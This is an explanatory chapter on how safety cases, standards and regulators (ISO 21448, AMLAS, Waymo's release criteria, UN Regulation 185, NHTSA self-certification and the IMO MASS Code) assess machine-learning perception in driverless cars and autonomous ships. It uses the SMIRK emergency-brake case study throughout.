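A crash record comes too late to justify a vehicle's first release, and each software update makes it less useful. Developers therefore also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They start with a claim about the whole vehicle, such as "the car does not hit pedestrians", and divide it into smaller claims until a test result, a calculation or a design review can support each one. The claims near the bottom of the argument are hard to support for a trained network, whereas for ordinary software they would rest on a specification.

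### Why functional safety is not enough

Functional safety is protection against harm from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. The general standard is IEC 61508, and carmakers use ISO 26262, which adapts it to road vehicles. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. A worse rating requires stricter development. Engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test, and measure how much of the code the tests run.

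These checks reveal little about a neural network. Its code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and running it on a single photograph may execute nearly every line. Its behaviour depends on millions of trained numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular requirement. Developers also have no full specification of a pedestrian, the same problem they face in formal verification, so they supply examples instead. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, call the distance between what people intend and what they can specify a "semantic gap". They note that leaving requirements implicit in the data is part of machine learning's appeal, but makes rare events such as accidents hard to deal with.

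A network can also cause harm without malfunctioning. It can miss a person against a low sun while running exactly as built on a faultless computer. ISO 26262 still applies to driverless cars, because brake controllers and memory chips fail, but it doesn't cover this case.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is protection against harm from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. It divides scenarios into four groups, illustrated here for a driverless car:

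| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian on a well-lit crossing, which the car handles in tests | A pedestrian against a low sun, whom the car sometimes misses in tests |
| Unknown | An odd vehicle that nobody has tested, but that the car would avoid | An odd vehicle that nobody has tested, and that the car would hit |

The aim is to shrink both groups of hazardous scenarios, known and unknown. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues summarise the process in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for an automatic emergency brake. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger each hazard, and change the design if the risk is too high. They test the known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones and add any they find to the known group. They can't find them all, so they also have to estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet one that remains unknown. SOTIF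 excludes deliberate attacks, such as putting stickers on a stop sign, so these need a separate security analysis.

Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how developers choose a benchmark, such as human drivers or an established system, derive a maximum rate of harm from it, and turn that rate into tests with clear pass marks. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes risk limits for the whole vehicle, checked against operating data, and further limits for individual scenarios.

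Suppose a car may hit a pedestrian at most once in 100 million km, and somebody steps out from behind a parked van once every 10,000 km. If the developer allots a tenth of the permitted collisions to this scenario, the car may hit the pedestrian in at most one of 100,000 such encounters.

### Three newer standards

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers AI in road vehicles, mainly machine learning. It adds methods for deriving safety requirements for a trained model, analysing datasets for safety problems, and combining numerical targets with qualitative arguments. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement than a full international standard.

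ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, covers the whole automated driving system and treats AI in an annex. It replaced a 2020 technical report in April 2025. It extends the safety case to matters outside the car, such as instructions for emergency crews, and to monitoring and software changes after release.

UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, is for vehicles that operate without human supervision. Its first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case built from explicit claims and gives developers long lists of points to consider. These lists are useful because they can include hazards that nobody on the team has thought of. The third edition, which added lorries in March 2023, is the latest listed.

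UL 4600 does not specify how well a pedestrian detector must perform. Borg and colleagues point out that SOTIF similarly leaves developers to work out how to collect evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

### From a pedestrian to a test result

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides many of those details for a learned component. Each of its six stages contributes part of the argument. Borg and colleagues applied all six to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator.

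| AMLAS stage | What it produces | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component, derived from those for the vehicle | Neither miss pedestrians nor cause needless braking |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets, and a check that they match stage 1 | Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, and separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification | Show pedestrians at distances of 10 to 100 m |
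| 4. Learning | The trained model, a record of its development and internal test results | A detector with about 7.5 million adjustable numbers |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that played no part in development | Tests on 208,884 new images |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the complete system, and a log of its errors | 38 driving scenarios, repeated with small random changes |

Developers can return to an earlier stage, for instance to collect more data when verification fails. AMLAS takes the vehicle's safety requirements as given, so a mistake in them carries over to the detector.

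SMIRK's ODD is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When radar predicts a collision within four seconds, the detector checks the camera image for a person. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images unlike the training data, and simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the combined confidence is high enough.

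A safety case claiming that the car doesn't hit pedestrians has to address two hazards. The car may fail to detect a pedestrian, or it may brake needlessly, which can also kill, for example if another car runs into the back. Borg and colleagues rated the first hazard as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. In a driverless car nobody could, so the same claim would need much stronger evidence.

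They then set numerical limits for the detector and wrote data requirements to match. The images had to show people standing, walking and running, from every angle and sometimes partly hidden. Each labelled box had to contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary. Engineers from a different company ran the verification, using three simulated people the developers had not trained on: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker.

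| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 1,000 images, within 80 m | 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The anomaly detector solved the problem of false detections but added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m. About 92% of these were of the construction worker, probably because nobody in the development images wore work clothes. The average miss rate stayed well below its limit despite this failure to detect a kind of pedestrian that a car might meet on a country road. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single error can make it miss a person for the rest of the encounter.

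The last result in the table does not meet the requirement as written, which is that 99% of sequences must contain no more than one miss. When Borg and colleagues checked the results, they allowed 3% of sequences to contain more than one miss instead of 1%, and concluded that SMIRK met every requirement.

### The same argument for a ship

At sea, a safety case claiming that a ship doesn't hit small boats must account for how slowly the ship responds. At 15 knots, the ship in the earlier steering example must begin a 30° turn about 1.4 km from a stationary boat to pass it 500 m away. If the software needs a minute to confirm the detection and choose a manoeuvre, the detector must find the boat at about 1.9 km. At that distance, a boat 2 m high would be only four pixels tall at Jokela and Kauvo's minimum resolution of 70 pixels per degree.

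The requirement could be to detect such a boat by the time it is 1.9 km away, and keep tracking it, in at least 99% of approaches, rather than in 99% of images. The training images would have to show boats of this size from a pitching ship, with sunlight from every direction and waves up to the ODD's height limit. Developers should keep all images of one boat in the same dataset, as SMIRK does with its human figures. Otherwise the test would partly measure whether the detector recognises boats it has already seen.

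As in the track tests described earlier, supporting the 99% figure with 95% confidence would take 299 approaches without a failure.

AMLAS allows a less strict requirement for a learned component when a component without machine learning backs it up. Radar can back up a camera in detecting steel ships, but it does not reliably detect kayaks, so for kayaks the safety claim would depend entirely on the camera. The best detector in the spring 2026 contest for small onboard computers found only 68% of obstacles, and a ship with that detection rate would still need a human lookout.

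### Waymo's twelve criteria

Few companies publish how they decide that a driverless car is ready. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide this, which also form the branches of its safety case.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and reduced those above a risk target |
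| Cybersecurity | How difficult and how harmful possible attacks would be |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that have not |
| Collision avoidance | Responses to other people's mistakes, compared with a reference such as a model of an attentive driver |
| Predicted collisions | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
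| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and delays to other vehicles |
| Rules of the road | Violations per mile or success rates per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones appear |
| Conservative severity | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible result |
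| Risk management | Progress in resolving risks above "very low" |
| Field safety | Problems in service, which may lead Waymo to suspend operations |

The high-severity criterion addresses SOTIF's unknown scenarios. If new dangerous scenarios appear less and less often, fewer probably remain, but only as long as the search keeps covering new conditions.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company applies this analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles. The specialist responsible for each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can also limit the mileage, restrict the locations or release the software in stages. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet combine all the risks into a single number, so the final decision is a judgement across all twelve.

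That is reasonable, but the paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell whether a release passed comfortably or barely. In August 2025, a few months after the criteria appeared, Waymo released software that made its cars drive past stopped school buses. That release presumably passed the review, even though one of the criteria covers traffic rules.

### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

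A developer usually starts a safety case intending to release the product, and may collect only the evidence that supports release. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in flight, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that work on its safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades.

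One remedy is to record counter-arguments, often called defeaters, and keep each one open until someone answers it. For SMIRK's requirement to find pedestrians whatever their appearance, an obvious counter-argument is that nobody in the training images wore work clothes. To answer it, the team would have had to compare how often SMIRK missed each simulated person, which would have revealed the problem with the construction worker. The paper's tables include these figures, but its discussion of weak groups focuses on children and partly hidden people.

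Independent assessment is another remedy, and the evidence from SMIRK is mixed. In a formal inspection, reviewers from the partner organisations added two missing requirements, on pedestrians' size and appearance. But neither the inspections nor the separate verification team corrected the 3% limit. The error may have been accidental, although it favoured the conclusion the SMIRK team wanted.

At Waymo, the team that writes the safety case is separate from those that develop and run the safety methods, and another internal reviewer checks the case for bias. Favarò and colleagues expect this to reduce confirmation bias but report no measurements of its effect. All these people work for Waymo, so an outside assessor would be a stronger check. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) says a safety case should also justify its acceptance criteria, but an outsider can hardly judge these without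 knowing the targets. Fear of liability can discourage companies from disclosing them. Borg and colleagues' industrial partners were so wary of liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

### Weak links between scores and crashes

SMIRK's target of 93% accuracy comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. The team later checked that the target worked in their simulator, but did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions. The requirements allow a 7% miss rate within 50 m. If those misses all fell on the same people, the detector could miss seven pedestrians in 100 completely. In the parked van example, the car may fail in at most one encounter in 100,000, so the driver or another system would have to compensate for all but one in 7,000 of the detector's failures.

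Tests of the complete vehicle can expose this kind of gap. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, but still hit the person in two. In one, somebody ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car hit them at 58 km/h, almost exactly its original speed. Hard braking at 7 m/s² from that distance would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 km/h, so the brakes must have taken effect much too late. The detector's score could not have shown this delay. Both scenarios still passed, because the test required only that the car start to brake.

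Detection scores can also make a system look worse than it is. Some of the detections counted as false for SMIRK were real pedestrians with badly fitting bounding boxes, and braking for them would have been correct.

### Arguments that go out of date

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that a traditional safety case largely stays valid until the next design change or certification. Driverless cars change much more often. The specialists Saeeda and Abraham interviewed described software updates that arrive faster than engineers can verify them. The written requirements then no longer match what the system does, and the hazard analysis may be out of date too.

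UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to check the claims in a safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold attached to a particular claim. If a safety case claims that a car waits for school buses in at least 9,999 of 10,000 encounters, the operator can count encounters and violations after each update. Ten violations in 10,000 encounters would be strong evidence that the claim is false, even if nobody had been hurt.

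Waymo reported no collisions from its school-bus violations, so its crash rate would not have revealed the problem, but a count of the violations could. However, a car that fails to recognise a bus's signals can't record its own violation. An indicator for this claim therefore needs data from outside the car, such as footage from the cameras on Austin's buses.

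## How regulators and classification societies approve cars and ships

A safety case is most useful when someone outside the company can reject it. In Europe and Japan, a government authority must approve a new type of car before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator intervenes later if something goes wrong. A ship needs certificates from its flag state (the country that registers it), which often delegates the technical work to a classification society.

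### Two UN regulations

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards, WP.29, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. There are two versions with much the same technical content, because the UN has two treaties on vehicle standards. The versions differ in legal force, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the members that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) comes under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can choose to turn into national law.

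Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 treaty on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months, around the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month" from adoption, which does not fit this procedure. The GTR has no common starting date. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member should begin to incorporate all or part of it, or explain in writing why it can't. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's delegate said her country's rules would build on the draft GTR and add more detail.

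Both versions apply only to systems that perform the whole driving task (Level 3 and above), so they do not cover Tesla's FSD (Supervised), which is a Level 2 feature. Regulation 185 covers buses and lorries as well as cars.

Because members recognise each other's approvals, much depends on the first one. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces the negotiating record, reports that Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive an approved vehicle. The British delegate replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. A lenient audit in one country could therefore let a car into many others.

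### What a manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, fixing them and deciding when a release is ready. Auditors check that these procedures cover the automated driving system from design to retirement. But a company with good procedures can still build a bad detector, so the manufacturer must also submit a safety case for the driving system itself.

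Evidence that a driverless car is safe has to come from simulation, track tests and tests on real roads. Manufacturers must show that their simulators and other test environments are credible, and regulators audit the tested scenarios to check that they cover the conditions the car can be expected to meet. Once the cars are in service, manufacturers must monitor them and report significant safety events.

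The cars must also store data for investigators. A May 2026 proposal to amend the GTR, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, specifies camera images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. If the impact in the Cruise crash had triggered such a recording, it would have shown the car starting to move again with the pedestrian underneath, but not its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

EU rules for fully automated vehicles require both performance tests and documentation from the manufacturer showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

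### The careful human driver

Under the UN rules, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed guidance text, treats this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they define and apply the concept, and could choose among several methods, none of which is preferred.

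The choice of method can decide the result. Waymo estimates that its car did better in the Santa Monica collision than an attentive driver travelling at the same speed would have. But a driver who had already slowed down beside the double-parked cars could have stopped in time. An assessor would have to decide which of these two drivers counts as competent and careful, and the proposed guidance leaves it to the manufacturer to answer first.

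### Machine learning and software updates under the UN rules

NHTSA's notice lists six kinds of provision in the draft GTR, none of them specific to machine learning. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft did contain a statement on the use of artificial intelligence, which two industry associations sought to clarify in December 2025.

In an earlier debate in the UN working party, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, a Russian expert argued that artificial intelligence is simply software and a design feature, so regulators should not set design requirements for it. He also thought it impossible to verify the performance of such systems, and suggested dealing with the risks through audits. The provisions that NHTSA lists are close to this position, because they subject neural networks to the same audit and safety case as hand-written code. But if nobody can verify how well a network performs, an audit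 of the company's procedures can't verify it either.

Software updates come under an older rule, UN Regulation No. 156. Manufacturers must assess each update and seek approval again if it affects anything the original approval covered. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that the carmakers' representative accepted this requirement for new versions of AI software. The requirement makes it impractical to sell a car whose network keeps training on the road, because the network would soon differ from the approved version.

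It is harder to tell which ordinary updates affect safety. The Waymo release that made cars drive past stopped school buses could have looked like a routine improvement.

Assessors will at first have to apply Regulation 185 without finished guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), WP.29 may adopt the guidance document in March 2027, about two months after the regulation is due to take effect. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the responsible working group has asked to amend both sets of rules, with final drafts due by January 2029. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" and not a definitive validation of the technology.

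### Self-certification in the United States

An American manufacturer certifies that its cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes and lights. NHTSA does not approve the cars before they go on sale. It can test them later, investigate defects and seek a recall, even for a fault that breaks no standard, as with Waymo's school-bus software.

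No US federal standard covers how well an automated driving system drives. A developer can therefore certify a driverless car without showing NHTSA how often it fails to detect pedestrians. Some states fill part of this gap by requiring permits. California, for example, used its permit system to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

Tesla's Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, is testing the limits of self-certification. Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, after certifying that they complied with all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ26002, the same day. The query, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA will examine the process and technical data behind the certification, and how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain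 standards did not apply.

Many standards assume that somebody is driving, so it can be unclear whether they apply to a driverless car. For example, if a standard specifies what a driver must be able to see in a mirror, a car with no driver or mirrors either breaks that standard or falls outside it. Under self-certification, the manufacturer makes the first decision. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes the agency's earlier research on how 81 of its standards apply to unusual designs. Zoox had certified its own taxis, which lack manual controls. In August 2025, NHTSA gave Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides and closed its investigation of that certification.

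The UN forum dealt with the same problem by amending about 90 existing regulations, alongside the new ones, so that they also work for vehicles without driver controls. This approach is slower, but it leaves manufacturers fewer decisions that they could make in their own favour.

AQ26002 may establish whether the Cybercab's hardware complies with the standards. It is much less likely to show whether Tesla's cameras and networks drive safely, because the standards do not cover that. To assess that, NHTSA would need a defect investigation, like the one into FSD in poor visibility. Such investigations usually begin after crashes or complaints.

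Self-certification let Waymo build up the operating record that now provides the best evidence about driverless cars, but it exposes the public to faults before the regulator can act. Approval before sale might not have prevented the school-bus violations, however. Waymo's own review evidently did not stop the faulty release, and an outside authority auditing the same evidence could have missed the fault too.

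### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, requires approval before use and gives regulators strong powers afterwards. It requires safety principles intended to make vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", almost the same phrase as in the UN rules. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. For example, a person in the driving seat is not guilty of speeding if the car was driving itself. If nobody is in the driving seat, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

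The act also makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold it in certain circumstances. This addresses a weakness that Cruise's incomplete crash reports exposed in any system that relies on the manufacturer's own evidence.

Most of the scheme depends on detailed regulations. As of June 2025, the government planned to complete them in the second half of 2027 and to allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

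### Which ships the MASS Code covers

For ships, the main international text is the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. It applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the principal treaty on ship safety. In general, these are ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. The code does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft or warships. It would not automatically cover any of the four ships in Japan's MEGURI2040 programme, because they all sail between Japanese ports and one is a passenger ferry. The IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller ships as far as practicable.

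The code can apply to a single function, such as collision avoidance, on a ship whose crew handles everything else. Ordinary automation does not make a ship a MASS, however, and the flag state uses the code only where it considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. Two flag states could therefore treat the same navigation system differently.

The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary. The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the next stages. In December 2026, the IMO's safety committee was due to begin planning an "experience-building phase", in which governments try out the code and collect data. Work on a mandatory version is to start in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. The IMO's road map includes a check on whether the mandatory code is mature enough, so the 2032 date could change.

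### Five steps to approval

The company seeking approval works through five steps with the flag state:

| Step | What the company supplies |
|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary design development | An account of how the ship will operate, called the concept of operations; an outline design; a first risk assessment |
| 2. Preliminary design approval | A full risk assessment; the division of tasks between people and software; a list of departures from existing rules; a test plan |
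| 3. Testing and simulation | Test reports that refer back to the plan |
| 4. Final approval | The final design; evidence that the ship meets the agreed criteria; proposed surveys and operating restrictions |
| 5. Operation | Revised documents if the approved concept, assumptions or conditions change |

The steps can overlap. During step 3, a ship can start work under a provisional certificate, which limits it to a certain area and period. It then needs extra safeguards, such as a temporary crew on board. Simulation can support the tests, but under the code it "should not replace full-scale testing".

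Autonomous ships are meant to reach the level of safety expected of conventional ships. Accident statistics can't show in advance that a ship will do so, because serious accidents are too rare, so the company and the flag state agree on more practical criteria and a plan for assessing them. This is sensible, but the result depends on how well the flag state's staff understand the system.

### Risk assessment and operating limits

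The risk assessment has to cover failures of single components and foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once, such as heavy rain that degrades both cameras and lidar. Designers should remove a hazard where they can and otherwise add independent safeguards in proportion to the risk.

The assessment then determines each system's operational design domain (ODD), including limits such as maximum wind speed and wave height. The adopted code keeps its 2024 draft's requirement that a system should be able to detect whether it is within its ODD. The operational envelope combines these limits with the ship's route, the traffic, the data links and the division of work between people and software.

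Suppose a ship's cameras work in waves of up to 2 m and its radar in waves of up to 4 m. In the open ocean, where nearly everything it meets is a large ship, the envelope might reasonably extend to 4 m. Near a coast with kayaks and small wooden boats, radar can't replace the cameras, so the limit should be 2 m. The code provides the framework for this reasoning but doesn't specify any of these numbers.

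### Software principles for learned components

Chapter 10 of the code sets out eight principles for software: proportionality, reliability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, accountability, robustness, controllability, and prevention of unintended bias. The code does not mention machine learning or artificial intelligence, although the IMO's announcement describes the ships as "AI-enabled". A neural network therefore has to meet the same principles as any other program.

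Some of the code's requirements are hard to apply to a neural network. The code calls for software to be explainable "for all decision-making processes", but engineers can't usually explain why a detector missed a particular boat. The same paragraph refers to auditable methods, data sources and design procedures, so the requirement could be read less strictly. A developer could meet this less strict version with the records that the AMLAS method produces.

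The code's principle on bias is a single sentence. For a detector, the obvious concern is a training set with few examples of some kinds of vessel. An assessor could use the principle to demand separate results for each kind, but the code does not specify how good those results must be.

The chapter also refers designers to existing standards for software quality and functional safety, such as IEC 61508, none of which were written specifically for machine learning.

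The code calls for an additional survey after major changes to autonomous or remote functions, such as an update that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of software. A retrained detector could be compatible, secure and stable and still miss boats that the old version found. The assessor would still have some grounds for a new test, because the examples are not exhaustive and another principle requires testing throughout the software's life. However, a mandatory code should mention retraining explicitly.

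### Navigation and the human master

Chapter 16 divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and following the route. A ship has to meet the requirements for a function only if software or a remote operator performs it. Evasive action must be timely, comply with the COLREGs and not create another intolerable risk, for example by turning the ship away from another vessel and towards a shoal. If the navigation system fails, there must be another way to operate the ship safely.

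The code allows remote operators to keep a watch without being on board, but the ship must still comply with the COLREG, including Rule 5 on lookout. The code does not settle the dispute over whether cameras and microphones satisfy that rule, so a flag state that wants to approve a ship with no one on the bridge will have to decide for itself.

Responsibility for the ship can pass from one human master to another during a voyage, but only one master can be in charge at a time. The navigation system may draw up or change a voyage plan, but the master must approve the plan before the system uses it.

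A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. If it adds a second ship, the flag state may have to review an approval based on one ship. Flag states can therefore limit how many ships each operator supervises, although the code sets no maximum. The code requires data to be stored for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. If the ship used a neural network, investigators could replay the recorded images to find out whether the network detected a boat, but they might not learn why it missed one.

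### What classification societies add

A flag state can authorise a classification society to issue the code's certificates. The societies also have their own, more detailed rules, and they check designs, witness tests and survey the finished ships. When a ship meets an optional set of rules, the society can record this by adding a label, called a notation, to the ship's class.

The Norwegian classification society DNV introduced its AROS notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships in January 2025. There are separate notations for navigation, engineering, operations and safety. Each shows whether the system provides remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy or full autonomy, and whether control is on board, elsewhere or shared. A ship might therefore have supervised autonomy for navigation but an ordinary engine room.

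ABS has had separate notations for autonomous and remote-control functions since 2021. In December 2026 it added requirements for uncrewed vessels, which have nobody aboard to restart a generator or fight a fire.

Companies often announce that a classification society has given a new concept "approval in principle". This means that the society has reviewed the concept, usually from early drawings and a preliminary risk assessment, and found no fundamental reason why it could not meet the rules. The approval does not cover the detailed design, the trained software or a finished ship, and it does not authorise anyone to operate a ship. The society normally issues it before full-scale tests, so it can't reflect their results.

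Type approval, which DNV gave to Avikus's HiNAS Control, goes further because it covers a specific product. But it does not allow a ship with that product to leave its bridge empty, since that decision concerns the whole ship and its crew.

Shipowners choose and pay the society that surveys their ships, which is a possible conflict of interest. Joint development can add to it. For example, ABS is reviewing the safety of the "conditional unmanned bridge" as a project partner, and might later have to judge a ship that uses the concept. Early involvement helps find problems while they are cheap to fix, but a flag state would be wise to have someone else check the final safety case.

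### Road and sea compared

| | Cars under UN Regulation No. 185 | Cars in the United States | Ships under the MASS Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An approval authority, whose decision other countries accept | The manufacturer; NHTSA can intervene later, and some states require permits | The flag state, or a society it authorises |
| Main evidence | Audit of the company, safety case, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads | The manufacturer's data on federal standards, which don't cover automated driving | Risk assessment, agreed test plan and full-scale tests |
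| Benchmark | A competent and careful human driver | The federal standards, and no unreasonable risk from defects | The safety expected of a conventional ship |
| Learned components | Same process as for other software | No federal requirement | Eight principles for all software |
| Updates | New approval if the update affects approved features | The manufacturer decides; NHTSA can seek a recall | Extra survey after major changes, including some software updates |
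| Status in December 2026 | Due to take effect around the end of January 2027 | In force | Voluntary; mandatory version planned for 2032 |

A flag state can assess an individual ship with its route and crew, and restrict it to waters where its cameras work well enough, whereas a car authority approves a type that may reach thousands of owners or passengers. However, a car fleet soon produces enough data to reveal a mistake in the approval, while a handful of ships may take decades to do so.

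### Can an assessor reject anything measurable?

Goal-based rules state what a vehicle must achieve and let the developer choose the method. Japan's delegate told WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, that the new car rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global technical regulation does not set a single "bright-line" measure of performance.

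Critics can reasonably object that the MASS Code gives assessors few concrete criteria. It forbids "intolerable risk", which it defines circularly as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable. The suggested traffic limit in its template for the operational envelope is "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles", and the company proposes the value of X.

Fixed pass marks are possible for a narrow task. UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If another car cuts in after moving sideways in plain view for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever

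t > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second and t is the time left before impact, in seconds. The formula assumes a delay of 0.35 seconds and then braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. An assessor can stage this on a track with a larger gap and reject a car that hits the target.

A driverless taxi in a city meets too many kinds of situation for a formula to cover each one. Under goal-based rules, an assessor can still reject a safety case that fails its own targets, but it is harder to reject one that meets a badly chosen target. The developers of SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, accepted a result that fell short of one of their own requirements. A competent assessor could have refused that result, even though no regulation had set the requirement. SMIRK's lenient limit for missed pedestrians would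 have been harder to reject, because SMIRK met it.

The main argument against fixed pass marks for the whole vehicle is that they would be premature. The association of American motor vehicle administrators, in AAMVA (2026), supports the draft GTR's focus on performance rather than prescriptive requirements. There are also good technical reasons for caution. A good average score can hide a dangerous weakness, and developers can train a system to pass a published test but little else. Pass marks also become outdated quickly. Leading systems from 2025 had about four times the success rate of those from 2023 on the Bench2Drive benchmark, so a mark that was demanding at first would soon have been far too low.

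This reply is convincing when applied to a single score meant to represent the safety of a car or ship, but much weaker when applied to specific abilities. The IMO already sets the distances at which a radar must detect small boats, and few would call that premature. A flag state could set a similar test for a camera lookout that includes small boats, low sun and a pitching deck. A car authority could set a minimum success rate for encounters with stopped school buses, and keep some test scenarios secret so that developers can't train on them.

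Regulators who don't yet know the right threshold can at least require the developer to commit to one before testing begins. Step 2 of the MASS Code comes close to this by requiring the company to submit its test plan and agree on criteria with the flag state. The IMO's experience-building phase could then show which criteria predict problems at sea, if governments record close encounters and crew interventions as well as completed voyages.
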